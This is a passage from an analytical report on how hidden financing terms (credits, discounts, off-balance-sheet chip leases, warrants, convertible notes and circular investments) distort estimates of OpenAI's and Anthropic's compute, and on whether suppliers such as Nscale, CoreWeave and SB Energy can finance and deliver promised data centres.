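The data also contain loops of investments and purchases. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, which agreed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. In a shorter loop, Nvidia invested in xAI, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Such loops can be a sign of circular financing, where a supplier's money comes back to it as sales. But a loop doesn't establish that the same money passed through every step, and Microsoft's $1.5 billion could have covered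 only 0.6% of the $250 billion contract.

### Why reported ties are a poor measure of compute

This dataset doesn't record the size of a tie, so Anthropic's contract with Amazon, which has a $110 billion minimum, and a small company's trial of a chatbot can each count as one tie in a given month. Counting Anthropic's three cloud contracts equally would give 3.0 effective suppliers instead of 2.65. The error is small because the contracts are broadly similar in size, but it would be much larger for a developer with one main supplier and several minor ones.

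Press attention also inflates the count of some ties. Microsoft didn't make a new investment in OpenAI every month, but the two have an investment tie in all 48 months of the data because journalists keep mentioning the old ones. Merging reports within a month removes some of this repetition, but a partnership that is in the news every month for four years still counts 48 times. About 80% of the monthly ties appear in only one document, so missing a single article can remove a less famous supplier from the data.

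Reports about the same deal can also disagree. In February 2026, 31 documents covered Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, and the sums ranged from roughly $20 billion to $100 billion, but all of the documents support the same tie. The concentration table leaves out proposals. The wider dataset includes them, such as ByteDance's plan to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips if Nvidia got permission to sell them in China.

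The dataset is more useful as an index of documents. Each tie has a date and a source link, so an analyst can quickly find reported suppliers that are missing from a developer's known contracts. The analyst then has to get the capacity, delivery date and exit terms from filings or the contract itself.

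## How do undisclosed credits, discounts and side deals distort the estimates?

Filings and contracts give sums of money far more often than numbers of chips. To convert money into chips, an analyst has to know what the developer actually paid for an hour of chip time, which companies usually keep private. A cloud company may accept credits in place of cash, give a large customer a discount, or add some of its own shares to the deal. A third company may promise to repay the lenders who financed the chips.

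The table sorts these terms by the mistake an analyst is likely to make without knowing about them.

| Hidden term | Documented case | How the developer's compute looks |
|---|---|---|
| Investment paid in credits | Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its stake in Moonshot with cloud credits | Too low |
| Volume discount | Cloud companies gave AI partners larger discounts than some they advertised | Too low |
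| Off-balance-sheet lease | A separate company bought about $35 billion of chips to lease to Anthropic | Too low |
| Revenue share | Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 | Too high |
| Warrant | An unnamed lessor issued one worth $1.128 billion | Too high |
| Convertible note | Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion | Too high |
| Backstop | Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt on Anthropic's leased chips | Too firm |
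| Priority right | Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI alone | Too firm, for other customers |

### Credits and discounts

The table shows the average fleet, in H100e, that Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for 2025 implies, with and without credits that the bill leaves out:

| Price per H100e-hour | No credits | Credits cover 10% of use | Credits cover 25% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
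| $1.95 | 398,000 | 442,000 | 531,000 |
| $1.50 | 518,000 | 575,000 | 690,000 |
| $1.00 | 776,000 | 863,000 | 1,035,000 |

If credits cover a quarter of use, an estimate based on cash spending will be a quarter too low, and the analyst has to raise it by a third. The price matters more, since lowering it from $1.95 to $1.00 nearly doubles the estimate.

$1.00 is probably close to the lowest price any developer pays. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's compute costs less than that, because DeepMind mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company. The estimate starts from a SemiAnalysis finding that the latest TPUs cost 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed. Anthropic also uses TPUs, but it rents them, and Google presumably charges it a margin.

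Even advertised discounts can be large. The FTC calculated that Google offered about 56% off one type of AI server to customers who committed for three years. An analyst who used the list price to estimate such a customer's chips from its spending would count only 44% of them. By contrast, an industry guide that the FTC cites lists 6% as a reasonable discount for a company that commits to spending $1 million a year with Amazon. The discounts that the largest developers negotiate are secret, so analysts are safer starting from market surveys of long contracts than from list prices.

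Credits are harder to correct for because their effect depends on which figure the analyst has. If a developer issues shares in return for credits, its audited expenses would normally include the credits as it uses them, but its cash payments would not. Journalists who report "cloud spending" rarely specify which figure they are using, so an analyst can overstate compute by adding credits to an expense that already includes them.

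The face value of a credit can also overstate how much compute it buys. Suppose a cloud company grants $100 million of credits that a developer must spend at a list price of $3 an hour, while large customers pay $1.50 in cash. The credits then buy only as much as $50 million in cash would.

The cloud spending Anthropic promised Amazon and Google alongside their investments needs no such correction. If Anthropic received cash from them and spent it on their compute, its cloud bill already includes that compute.

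### The Broadcom chip lease

The largest documented side arrangement pays for TPUs supplied by Broadcom. A special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own certain assets and owe the debt on them, would buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) reported that the two investment firms were in talks to lend the money. By early June they were selling the debt to other lenders, according to Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), which put the total at roughly $36 billion.

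Broadcom (2026) confirmed the deal on 9 June, announcing $35 billion of financing for more than 1 GW of capacity for Anthropic. The capacity is due to be installed from mid-2026 at sites based on Fluidstack, a cloud company. The three parts of the debt Smalera lists add up to $35.5 billion, so the difference between $35 billion and $36 billion is probably rounding.

This kind of lease can lead analysts to underestimate a developer's compute, because the vehicle owes the debt. Lenders reportedly expected Anthropic to keep the debt off its balance sheet. In the summer of 2026, an analyst who looked only for chips Anthropic owned or contracts with Amazon and Google could have missed more than a gigawatt of compute. Anthropic's prospectus has since made its chip leases easier to see.

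Converting the rent into chips at a cloud price causes a second error. Spread over five years, $35 billion is $7 billion a year before interest. At the usual $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 530,000 H100e. But Epoch AI puts Google's TPU fleet at about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, so 1 GW of TPUs would provide about a million H100e. The cloud price is too high here because it also covers a building, electricity and staff, which Anthropic pays for separately. The chips alone work out at about $0.80 per H100e-hour. That figure would be higher with interest, or if the gigawatt includes cooling and so powers fewer chips, but using $1.50 is still likely to underestimate the number of chips.

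### What the backstop hides

Broadcom did not mention its own guarantee in the announcement. Campbell and Pau reported in The Information the following week that Broadcom was providing a "key financial backstop" for the order. capefearadvisors put the amount at $29 billion, based on filings by Broadcom, Google, Apollo and Apollo's insurance business, Athene. Broadcom's filing on the guarantee refers only to "a customer", but its press release names Anthropic.

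Lenders took on only about $6 billion of the $35 billion loan without Broadcom's guarantee, so Anthropic's ability to finance the next gigawatt in the same way depends partly on how much more Broadcom is willing to guarantee. An analyst who knew about the loan but not the guarantee might conclude that lenders had trusted Anthropic with the full $35 billion.

Broadcom has already tried to arrange a larger deal. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* describes a senior part of about $60 billion to $70 billion, which would be repaid first and which Broadcom would partly guarantee, and a junior part of roughly $30 billion. Broadcom says its partnership with Apollo and Blackstone is designed to support more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. The June financing covers only about 5% of that capacity, and the rest is still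 only planned.

A backstop also protects the lenders but not the developer's training schedule. If the chips arrive late, Broadcom's guarantee doesn't give Anthropic other chips in the meantime.

Analysts might also count Broadcom's support twice. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus includes $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom. It isn't clear how much this overlaps with the $35 billion from June, so adding the two could overstate Anthropic's funding.

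### Priority rights

Priority rights determine which customers get chips first when a supplier runs short. Suppose a cloud company has promised 200,000 H100e to each of two developers but has only 300,000 ready. An analyst who knows only the contract sizes would expect each developer to get 150,000. But if one has a private right to be served first, it gets 200,000 and the other gets 100,000.

Microsoft publicly gave OpenAI the strongest known form of priority in 2020, when it built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft has promised any developer first claim on chips in 2027. Anthropic warns that its suppliers may put their own needs first, which suggests that its contracts don't fully prevent them from doing so.

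### Revenue shares and warrants

Developers' payments to cloud companies sometimes include a share of the revenue from their models as well as rent for compute. In 2025 close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, but some of that may have been revenue share. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, so every 10% it shared with Microsoft would be about $1.3 billion. An analyst who mistook that $1.3 billion for rent at $1.95 per H100e-hour would overestimate OpenAI's compute by about 77,000 H100e.

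Counting the revenue Anthropic shares with its cloud partners as extra compute would have overstated its bill slightly in 2025 but could overstate it by much more in 2026. Anthropic shared $360 million in 2025, about 5% of its cloud bill. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic gives its partners between 20% and 40% of the revenue from models sold through their clouds. Those sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, or about $7.8 billion. At Epoch AI's rates, the partners' share would be $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion, so counting the partners' share as extra compute would overstate the bill by 17% to 35%.

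A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price. Cape Fear Advisors found that a company leasing capacity to Anthropic had issued one with a filed value of $1.128 billion, though the company's name is withheld from the filings. If Anthropic received the warrant as part of the lease, some of its rent may pay for the warrant, so dividing the whole rent by a market price would overestimate the number of chips. At $1.50 an hour, $1.128 billion would rent about 86,000 H100e for one year, or 17,000 for five years.

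Giving a customer shares has a similar effect. CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its own stock alongside contracts worth about $22 billion. This amounts to a rebate of roughly 1.6%, which is too small to matter given the uncertainty about prices.

### Models served through partners' clouds

OpenAI and Anthropic both let cloud companies sell access to their models, but the two have handled revenue and computing costs differently. Anthropic pays for the computing, records everything customers pay as its own revenue, and then gives the cloud company its share. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, Microsoft paid for the computing and OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue. OpenAI's share ended in April 2026.

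Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so its estimate for Anthropic includes these chips and its estimate for OpenAI probably doesn't. It thinks the choice could change the figures by about 10% to 25%. The lower end is its estimate for Anthropic, and the upper end is the most that Microsoft's chips would add to OpenAI's fleet. Using the same rule for both companies widens OpenAI's lead:

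| Chips serving models through partners' clouds, end of 2025 | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted for Anthropic only, as Epoch AI does | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Left out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 62% |
| Counted for both | Up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | At least 55% |

It is better to leave these chips out of training forecasts for both companies, since the developer may be unable to move them to research. Counting them makes more sense when comparing how many customers each company can serve.

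The 10% estimate for Anthropic is rough. Anthropic reportedly gives its partners about half of the gross margin (the revenue left after paying for computing) on these sales. If the margin is between 40% and 80%, the partners' $360 million implies sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion. At $1.8 billion, sales through partners' clouds would have been 40% of Anthropic's revenue. Less than half of Anthropic's compute served customers in 2025, so if those sales needed as much compute per dollar as its other products, almost 20% of its compute could have been on partners' clouds.

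The share may have grown since. Downing reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and 48% of its revenue came through partners' clouds. On the same assumption about compute per dollar, up to 16% of its compute went to serving those sales.

### Why Anthropic's spending and power disagree

Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's power capacity at the end of the year was about 74% of its own. Anthropic therefore seems to have got almost 1.8 times as much capacity per dollar.

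Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its chips, used less efficient chips, or counted its costs differently. The table moves from power to spending in steps to test the timing and efficiency explanations. The average for the year assumes that both fleets grew at a steady exponential rate from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024.

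| What the analyst compares | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Power at the end of 2025, as OpenAI gave it | 74% |
| Power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates | 71% |
| Computing power at the end of 2025 | 68% |
| Average computing power during 2025 | 63% |
| Cloud spending during 2025 | 42% |

Chip efficiency explains very little, because Epoch AI estimates 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and about 890 for OpenAI. Steady growth explains only a little more: Anthropic's fleet grew faster than OpenAI's during the year, so its average was further below its year-end level.

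Most of the gap comes from the last step. On these figures, Anthropic paid about $1.38 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $2.07. That difference is plausible because a large part of Anthropic's fleet was Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, which cost less than Nvidia's chips, and because $1.38 is within SemiAnalysis's range for multi-year contracts.

If Anthropic instead paid the same price as OpenAI, then with steady growth its $6.8 billion would imply a fleet of only about 610,000 H100e at the end of the year. That is hard to believe, because Amazon's two sites alone probably supplied more.

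Late growth could make the equal-price explanation work only if it was extreme, with Anthropic's fleet staying at 209,000 H100e until about the start of November and then growing by almost a million. Some of its growth probably did come late, which would mean that Anthropic paid somewhat more than $1.38.

Credits could also account for the last step, but they would have had to cover about a third of Anthropic's use, and there is no public evidence of credits on that scale. Anthropic's bill also includes computing on partners' clouds, while OpenAI's doesn't. Removing it would lower Anthropic's spending to about 38% of OpenAI's, which if anything makes the puzzle harder to solve.

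OpenAI's memo may also have been wrong about Anthropic's power capacity. But OpenAI was telling investors how far ahead it was, so it had more reason to understate that capacity than to exaggerate it, and a higher true figure would make the mismatch larger. Cheaper chips are therefore the best single explanation, though late growth probably added to the effect.

### Amazon's notes

Convertible notes can make a developer look much richer or much poorer than it is. Amazon and Anthropic gave different values for the same notes on 30 September 2026:

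| Valuation | Total | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 September | $130.5 billion | $70.91 |
| Amazon, 30 September | $146.2 billion | $79.44 |
| At the offering price, 18 November | $152.8 billion | $83.00 |

The $15.7 billion gap comes from Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of the two companies' filings. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's first-quarter report, which confirms that Amazon records the notes at an estimated fair value, then $42.2 billion. Fortune gives the same figure. Amazon's estimate for September took into account "anticipated securities offerings".

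The notes convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, so their value rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The November offering price was above both estimates, and Amazon's estimate was closer to it. That doesn't prove Amazon was right in September, because investors learned a lot about Anthropic in the following seven weeks.

None of this changes how many chips Anthropic can rent. At $1.50 an hour, $15.7 billion would rent about 1.2 million H100e for a year, as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but neither company gained or lost that money. Similarly, Amazon valued its whole position in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, about 13 times the $18 billion it had invested, but only the invested money could have paid for compute.

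The notes also distort Anthropic's losses. When they rise in value, Anthropic has to record the increase as a cost. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic lost about $80 billion on paper, mainly because of the notes, but had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to Mowshowitz. An analyst who read the $80 billion as money spent would badly underestimate Anthropic's ability to pay for compute.

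### Reporting the range

Hidden terms mostly change how much compute a dollar buys, so they most distort estimates that start from spending. The table compares four ranges for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. The spending rows start from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and assume steady exponential growth.

| Evidence | Assumptions | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour, no credits | 0.94–1.30 million |
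| Spending | $1.00–1.95 per H100e-hour, credits cover up to 25% of use | 0.68–2.95 million |
| Power | Epoch AI's 90% interval | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Known sites | Amazon's Indiana campus, and probably its Mississippi site | At least 0.47 million, probably 0.67 million |

The narrow spending range looks more precise than the power estimate only because it assumes that Anthropic paid a market price and used no credits. Under looser assumptions about price and credits, the top of the range is more than four times the bottom.

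The wider spending range is an outer bound, not a 90% interval. Its top combines the lowest price with the most credits. A cloud company may offer credits as another form of discount, so applying both in full could count the same concession twice.

The power estimate can limit how large the hidden credits and discounts were. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, credits could have covered up to about a third of Anthropic's use before its implied fleet exceeded the top of Epoch AI's range, but at $1.30 they could have covered only about a sixth. Heavy discounts and heavy credits together would imply more chips than the power estimate allows.

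A usable report of Anthropic's compute would therefore give the power-based range of 0.84 to 1.72 million H100e and note that this includes chips serving customers through partners' clouds. It would list the minimum from known sites separately, because that figure doesn't depend on price or on OpenAI's memo. Guarantees and exit rights should be counted in the probability that capacity arrives and stays, because widening the chip range for them would confuse how much compute a developer has with how long it can keep it.

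### Which disclosures would help most

The best disclosure would be the number of chips of each type running on a given date, because it would remove the need to guess prices, credits or power efficiency. The table shows how much uncertainty each disclosure could eliminate for Anthropic at the end of 2025, expressed as the ratio of the high estimate to the low one. These uncertainties overlap, so the ratios can't be multiplied together.

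| Disclosure | High estimate ÷ low estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips running on a stated date, by type | 2.0 |
| Average price per H100e-hour, if the analyst uses spending | 1.95 |
| Share of use paid for with credits, if the analyst uses spending | Up to 1.33 |
| Compute used to serve models through partners' clouds | About 1.1 |

OpenAI could settle a difference of about 0.7 million H100e, without revealing any prices, by saying whether its 1.9 GW includes cooling.

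Developers are less likely to publish what they pay, because if other customers learned that a supplier had given one of them a large discount, they would demand the same. But a developer could publish the average price it pays across all its suppliers, which would narrow the spending estimate without exposing any single contract.

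## Can the suppliers and their lenders deliver what they have promised?

Suppliers still have to raise money, buy chips, finish buildings and connect electricity for much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic expect to use in 2028. A failure at any of these steps would delay the compute.

### From a promise to pay to a working data centre

In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the neocloud Nscale up to about $44.6 billion over six years for compute at Monarch, Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* puts the capacity at about 460 MW of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems. If the computers drew all 460 MW and were only as efficient as Blackwells, they would provide about 557,000 H100e at $1.52 an hour each. Rubin chips should be more efficient, so Monarch alone could probably host the 500,000-H100e training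 run in the example above.

Nscale can't pay for this from its own sales, which were $33 million in 2025. The full campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. A project like this goes through four steps:

1. The developer promises to pay for the compute.
2. The supplier shows that promise to lenders and investors, who advance money against the payments they expect.
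3. The supplier buys chips, pays builders and arranges electricity.
4. The data centre opens, the developer starts paying, and the supplier repays its lenders.

Nscale still needs to raise at least $30 billion in debt and equity to complete Anthropic's capacity at Monarch, and has postponed its share offering to 2027, according to Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026).

Small suppliers can borrow large sums when the customer is strong. In August, Nscale (2026) announced two loans totaling about $3 billion for sites in Texas and North Carolina. It can draw the money in stages. Both loans have investment-grade ratings, probably because the lenders have a claim on the sites' assets and expect a reliable customer to pay the rent.

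The chain can break at five points:

| Link | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue | The developer can't pay, or lenders fear that it won't | Investors' reaction to OpenAI's revenue in October 2026 |
| Supplier's credit | Lenders refuse, or charge too much | CoreWeave's bonds in the same month |
| Chips | Chips arrive late or don't work | Overheating GB200 racks in early 2025 |
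| Construction | Builders run late or equipment fails | Cooling leaks and a fire at Nscale's site in Norway |
| Electricity | The grid or a power plant isn't ready | Nscale's site at Loughton, England |

Suppose each of the five links has a 90% chance of holding. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Links at one site often fail for the same reason, so the chance that all five hold is somewhat higher.

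### Suppliers with profits and suppliers with loans

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres from operating cash, while neoclouds such as CoreWeave rely on outside funding, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by about $7.5 billion, and its net interest expense was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. EconoTimes reports that the company plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the whole year, almost three times its expected revenue.

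The hyperscalers also borrow, and were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). But if lenders withdrew, Alphabet could use its advertising profits to finish the sites already under construction, while a neocloud might have to leave its own half built. Oracle is in between, because it has a large established business but has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

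A rich supplier can depend on a poorer one to fulfil its contracts. Microsoft has agreed to pay Nscale up to about $43.8 billion through 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A developer that rents from Microsoft may therefore be relying on Nscale's lenders without a contract with Nscale.

CoreWeave now gets much of its funding from customers. They paid it $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations generated, and it expects about $9 billion of prepayments. These payments help CoreWeave build without issuing new bonds. They also expose customers to a risk like a lender's, since a customer could lose part of its advance if CoreWeave failed before delivering the compute.

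### Commitments compared with revenue

Dividing a supplier's commitments by its yearly revenue gives a rough idea of how much it has to grow. Cape Fear Advisors calculated these ratios from company filings:

| Supplier | Commitments | Revenue in last full year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion of RPO | $67.4 billion | 9.9 |
| SB Energy | $439 billion of backlog | $213.5 million | 2,057 |
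| Nscale | $103.4 billion of total contract value | $33.0 million | 3,133 |

SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, develops power plants and data centres, and its main data-centre customer is OpenAI. Latitude Media (2026) read SB Energy's registration statement separately and reports the same backlog. The rounded figures in the table give a ratio of 2,056 for SB Energy and match the published ratios for the other two.

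The two very high ratios are partly a result of the year chosen. Nscale's revenue passed $100 million in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate its ratio would be about 260. Nscale has told investors that its contracts could bring in $18.1 billion a year, according to The Next Web (2026). At that level the ratio would be 5.7, lower than Oracle's is now. Once all the capacity is running, the ratio mostly measures how many years the contracts have left.

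The three companies also count different things. Nscale uses its own definition of total contract value. Its remaining performance obligations (RPO) and minimum lease payments came to $58.4 billion in June, before the Anthropic contract, and using that figure gives a ratio of 1,770. SB Energy describes its backlog in its filing as "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions".

The ratio also doesn't include debt or profit. CoreWeave's backlog of $132.5 billion is about ten times its expected revenue for 2026, almost the same as Oracle's ratio, but CoreWeave has no established software business to help it through a bad year. Cape Fear Advisors caution that a high ratio is normal before a supplier delivers its capacity and doesn't predict whether the contracts will pay.

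The amount of capacity that already exists is more informative. Only $2.6 billion of Nscale's contract value, or 2.5%, was for active capacity at the end of August. SB Energy had no data centre in operation and expected to earn only about $1 billion, or 0.2%, of its backlog within two years. CoreWeave, by comparison, expected in March to earn 36% of its remaining performance obligations within two years.

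### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in a developer, which also earns $50 million from its customers. The developer pays a cloud company $150 million for compute. The cloud company spends $100 million on chips from the chip maker and $40 million on buildings and electricity.

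| Company | Money in | Money out | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | $100 million from chip sales | $100 million invested, $30 million to make the chips | $30 million less cash, and shares in the developer |
| Developer | $100 million from the chip maker, $50 million from customers | $150 million for compute | A trained model |
| Cloud company | $150 million from the developer | $140 million for chips, buildings and electricity | $10 million and the chips |

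The chip maker reports $100 million of sales, but it supplied the money for them. In effect, it exchanged chips that cost $30 million to make for shares in the developer. Only $50 million came from the developer's customers. To rent the same compute next year without new investment, the developer would have to triple its sales.

OpenAI and SB Energy have an arrangement of this kind. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were investing $1 billion in SB Energy, and that OpenAI would lease 1.2 GW from the company, which would in turn become a major OpenAI customer. SB Energy later committed to buying at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028, a tiny amount compared with the leases.

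The shareholdings matter more. OpenAI also has warrants in SB Energy (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*). In August it signed 17 more leases for about 8 GW at a campus in southern Ohio. Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested in SB Energy and guarantees the residual value of equipment. Nvidia would cover part of the loss if the equipment turned out to be worth less than expected.

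Cape Fear Advisors argues that such arrangements are common in industries that must spend money long before they earn any. Car makers lend to car buyers for a similar reason. A chip maker may also be better able than a bank to judge whether a developer will succeed, and its investment pays for real chips that people use.

The argument is strongest when a developer's revenue from outside customers already covers its compute spending. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, more than the $9.86 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion in September, about the same as its planned compute spending for 2026, but it also has to pay salaries and other costs.

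One failure can cause several losses for the same company. If the developer in the example collapsed, the chip maker would lose its $100 million of shares as well as next year's sales, while an ordinary supplier would lose only the sales. If the chip maker had also guaranteed the cloud company's loans, it would have to pay those too. SB Energy faces a similar risk, because it could lose an investor and its largest tenant at the same time if OpenAI got into trouble.

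Circular financing is therefore a small worry for compute that customer revenue already supports, but a much larger one for capacity due in 2028. Developers will need to pay for that capacity with revenue they haven't yet earned, and if that revenue didn't come, some of their suppliers would have less money to help them.

### The fall in suppliers' shares in October 2026

On 8 October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. According to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, investors had produced the higher figure by adding sales through cloud partners to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts those sales.

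The correction didn't reduce the money OpenAI could spend on compute, because the extra revenue belonged to its partners. OpenAI also said that its revenue rate had grown 77% during the third quarter. But anyone who had used the $70 billion figure to judge its ability to pay now had to use one almost 30% lower.

Shares in its suppliers fell that day, and fell further the following week. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*, give these falls:

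| Company | 8 October | 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 8% | More than 15.5% |
| Oracle | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| AMD | 4% | 5.7% |

Moadel (2026) pointed out in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* that shares in other cloud software companies barely moved on 8 October. This suggests that investors were worried mainly about companies that had borrowed to build for AI. Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of OpenAI in filings by seven of the affected companies on 8 or 9 October, so the suppliers had announced no change to OpenAI's contracts in those filings.

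The second fall followed a chart on X of a $1.25 billion batch of CoreWeave bonds, whose yield had briefly passed 15%. A yield is the return a buyer gets at the bond's current price, so it rises when investors sell and the price drops. CoreWeave's payments on those bonds stayed the same, but it would probably have had to offer a similar return on new unsecured bonds, about twice the average rate on its existing debt. It reportedly owed about $50 billion in total, and its third-quarter interest works out at roughly 7% a year on that sum.

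CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue was about twice its debt, and its chief executive told employees that the backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". This comparison makes CoreWeave's position look safer than it is, because the company also has to pay for electricity, staff and chips it hasn't bought yet before it can earn that revenue.

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October, according to trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). In November the company reported higher revenue than analysts expected and raised its forecast for the year. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that it had also ruled out new unsecured debt for now. CoreWeave could still take on secured debt, which is backed by particular assets such as its chips and contracts.

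Elon Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres. CoreWeave's spending plans suggest that he was exaggerating, and his company SpaceX competes with CoreWeave and other neoclouds for tenants. Still, Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic had added a warning to its prospectus that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose financing.

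The October episode matters to a compute forecast mostly for sites that suppliers haven't yet financed, because chips already in operation kept running. CoreWeave supplies several leading developers, so bad news about OpenAI's revenue could also delay compute for Anthropic or Meta.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion about the whole financial system on 26 November. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Uncertainty about data-centre construction and future AI earnings had already made asset prices more volatile.

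The report estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and isn't a forecast of losses (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Some of these commitments will pay for data centres that earn money for decades.

The Bank of England found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. Its warning is a good reason to treat suppliers' failures as linked, but it doesn't include a probability that any particular data centre will open late.

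### Delays and cancellations

Power has caused some of the clearest delays. The table compares earlier plans with the latest known dates:

| Project | Earlier plan | Latest known position | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, England: Nscale for Microsoft | 50 MW by the first quarter of 2027 | Full grid power not before the 2030s; Microsoft cancelled in October 2026 | Grid connection |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico: Oracle for OpenAI | 2.45 GW; Oracle says its schedule is unchanged | Possibly one or two years late | Gas supply for its fuel cells |
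| SB Energy's first data centres | In service from 2026 | None running by September 2026; revenue expected at the end of the year at the earliest | Still under construction |
| Southern Ohio campus: SB Energy for OpenAI | About 8 GW, leased in August 2026 | 2028 at the earliest | Gas plant has no financing or construction contract |
| Coastal Georgia: OpenAI | A $20 billion data centre | Delayed in August 2026, with no known new date | Problem with the utility |

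*Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the Loughton cancellation. Nscale says it remains committed to the site and is looking for other sources of power. The estimate for Project Jupiter is from SemiAnalysis, as reported by ServerNews in *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Stocktwits' *OpenAI And SoftBank To Invest $1B In SB Energy* reports SB Energy's plan to open its first sites in 2026, and *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) covers the Georgia delay.

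A two-year delay to Project Jupiter would matter far more to OpenAI than several small cancellations. Jupiter could power almost 3 million H100e if all of its electricity went to the computers, well above OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Loughton's 50 MW would have powered about 60,000 H100e with Blackwell chips, too few to change any leading developer's position.

A regulatory-information company counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026, according to iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. The count leaves out projects that went ahead on time, so an analyst can't calculate a failure rate from it. News coverage has the same bias, because sites that open on schedule rarely make headlines.

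In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. Half is an upper limit, and a late site may open only a few months behind schedule. But as a rough check on a forecast, the figure suggests that an analyst shouldn't assume every supplier will deliver on time.

A supplier's profits are a better guide to whether it can finance a site than to when the site will open. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) found that shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threatened even projects backed by big technology companies. Microsoft could easily have afforded the rent at Loughton, but that didn't bring the grid connection forward.

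### Can another company take over a failed supplier's data centre?

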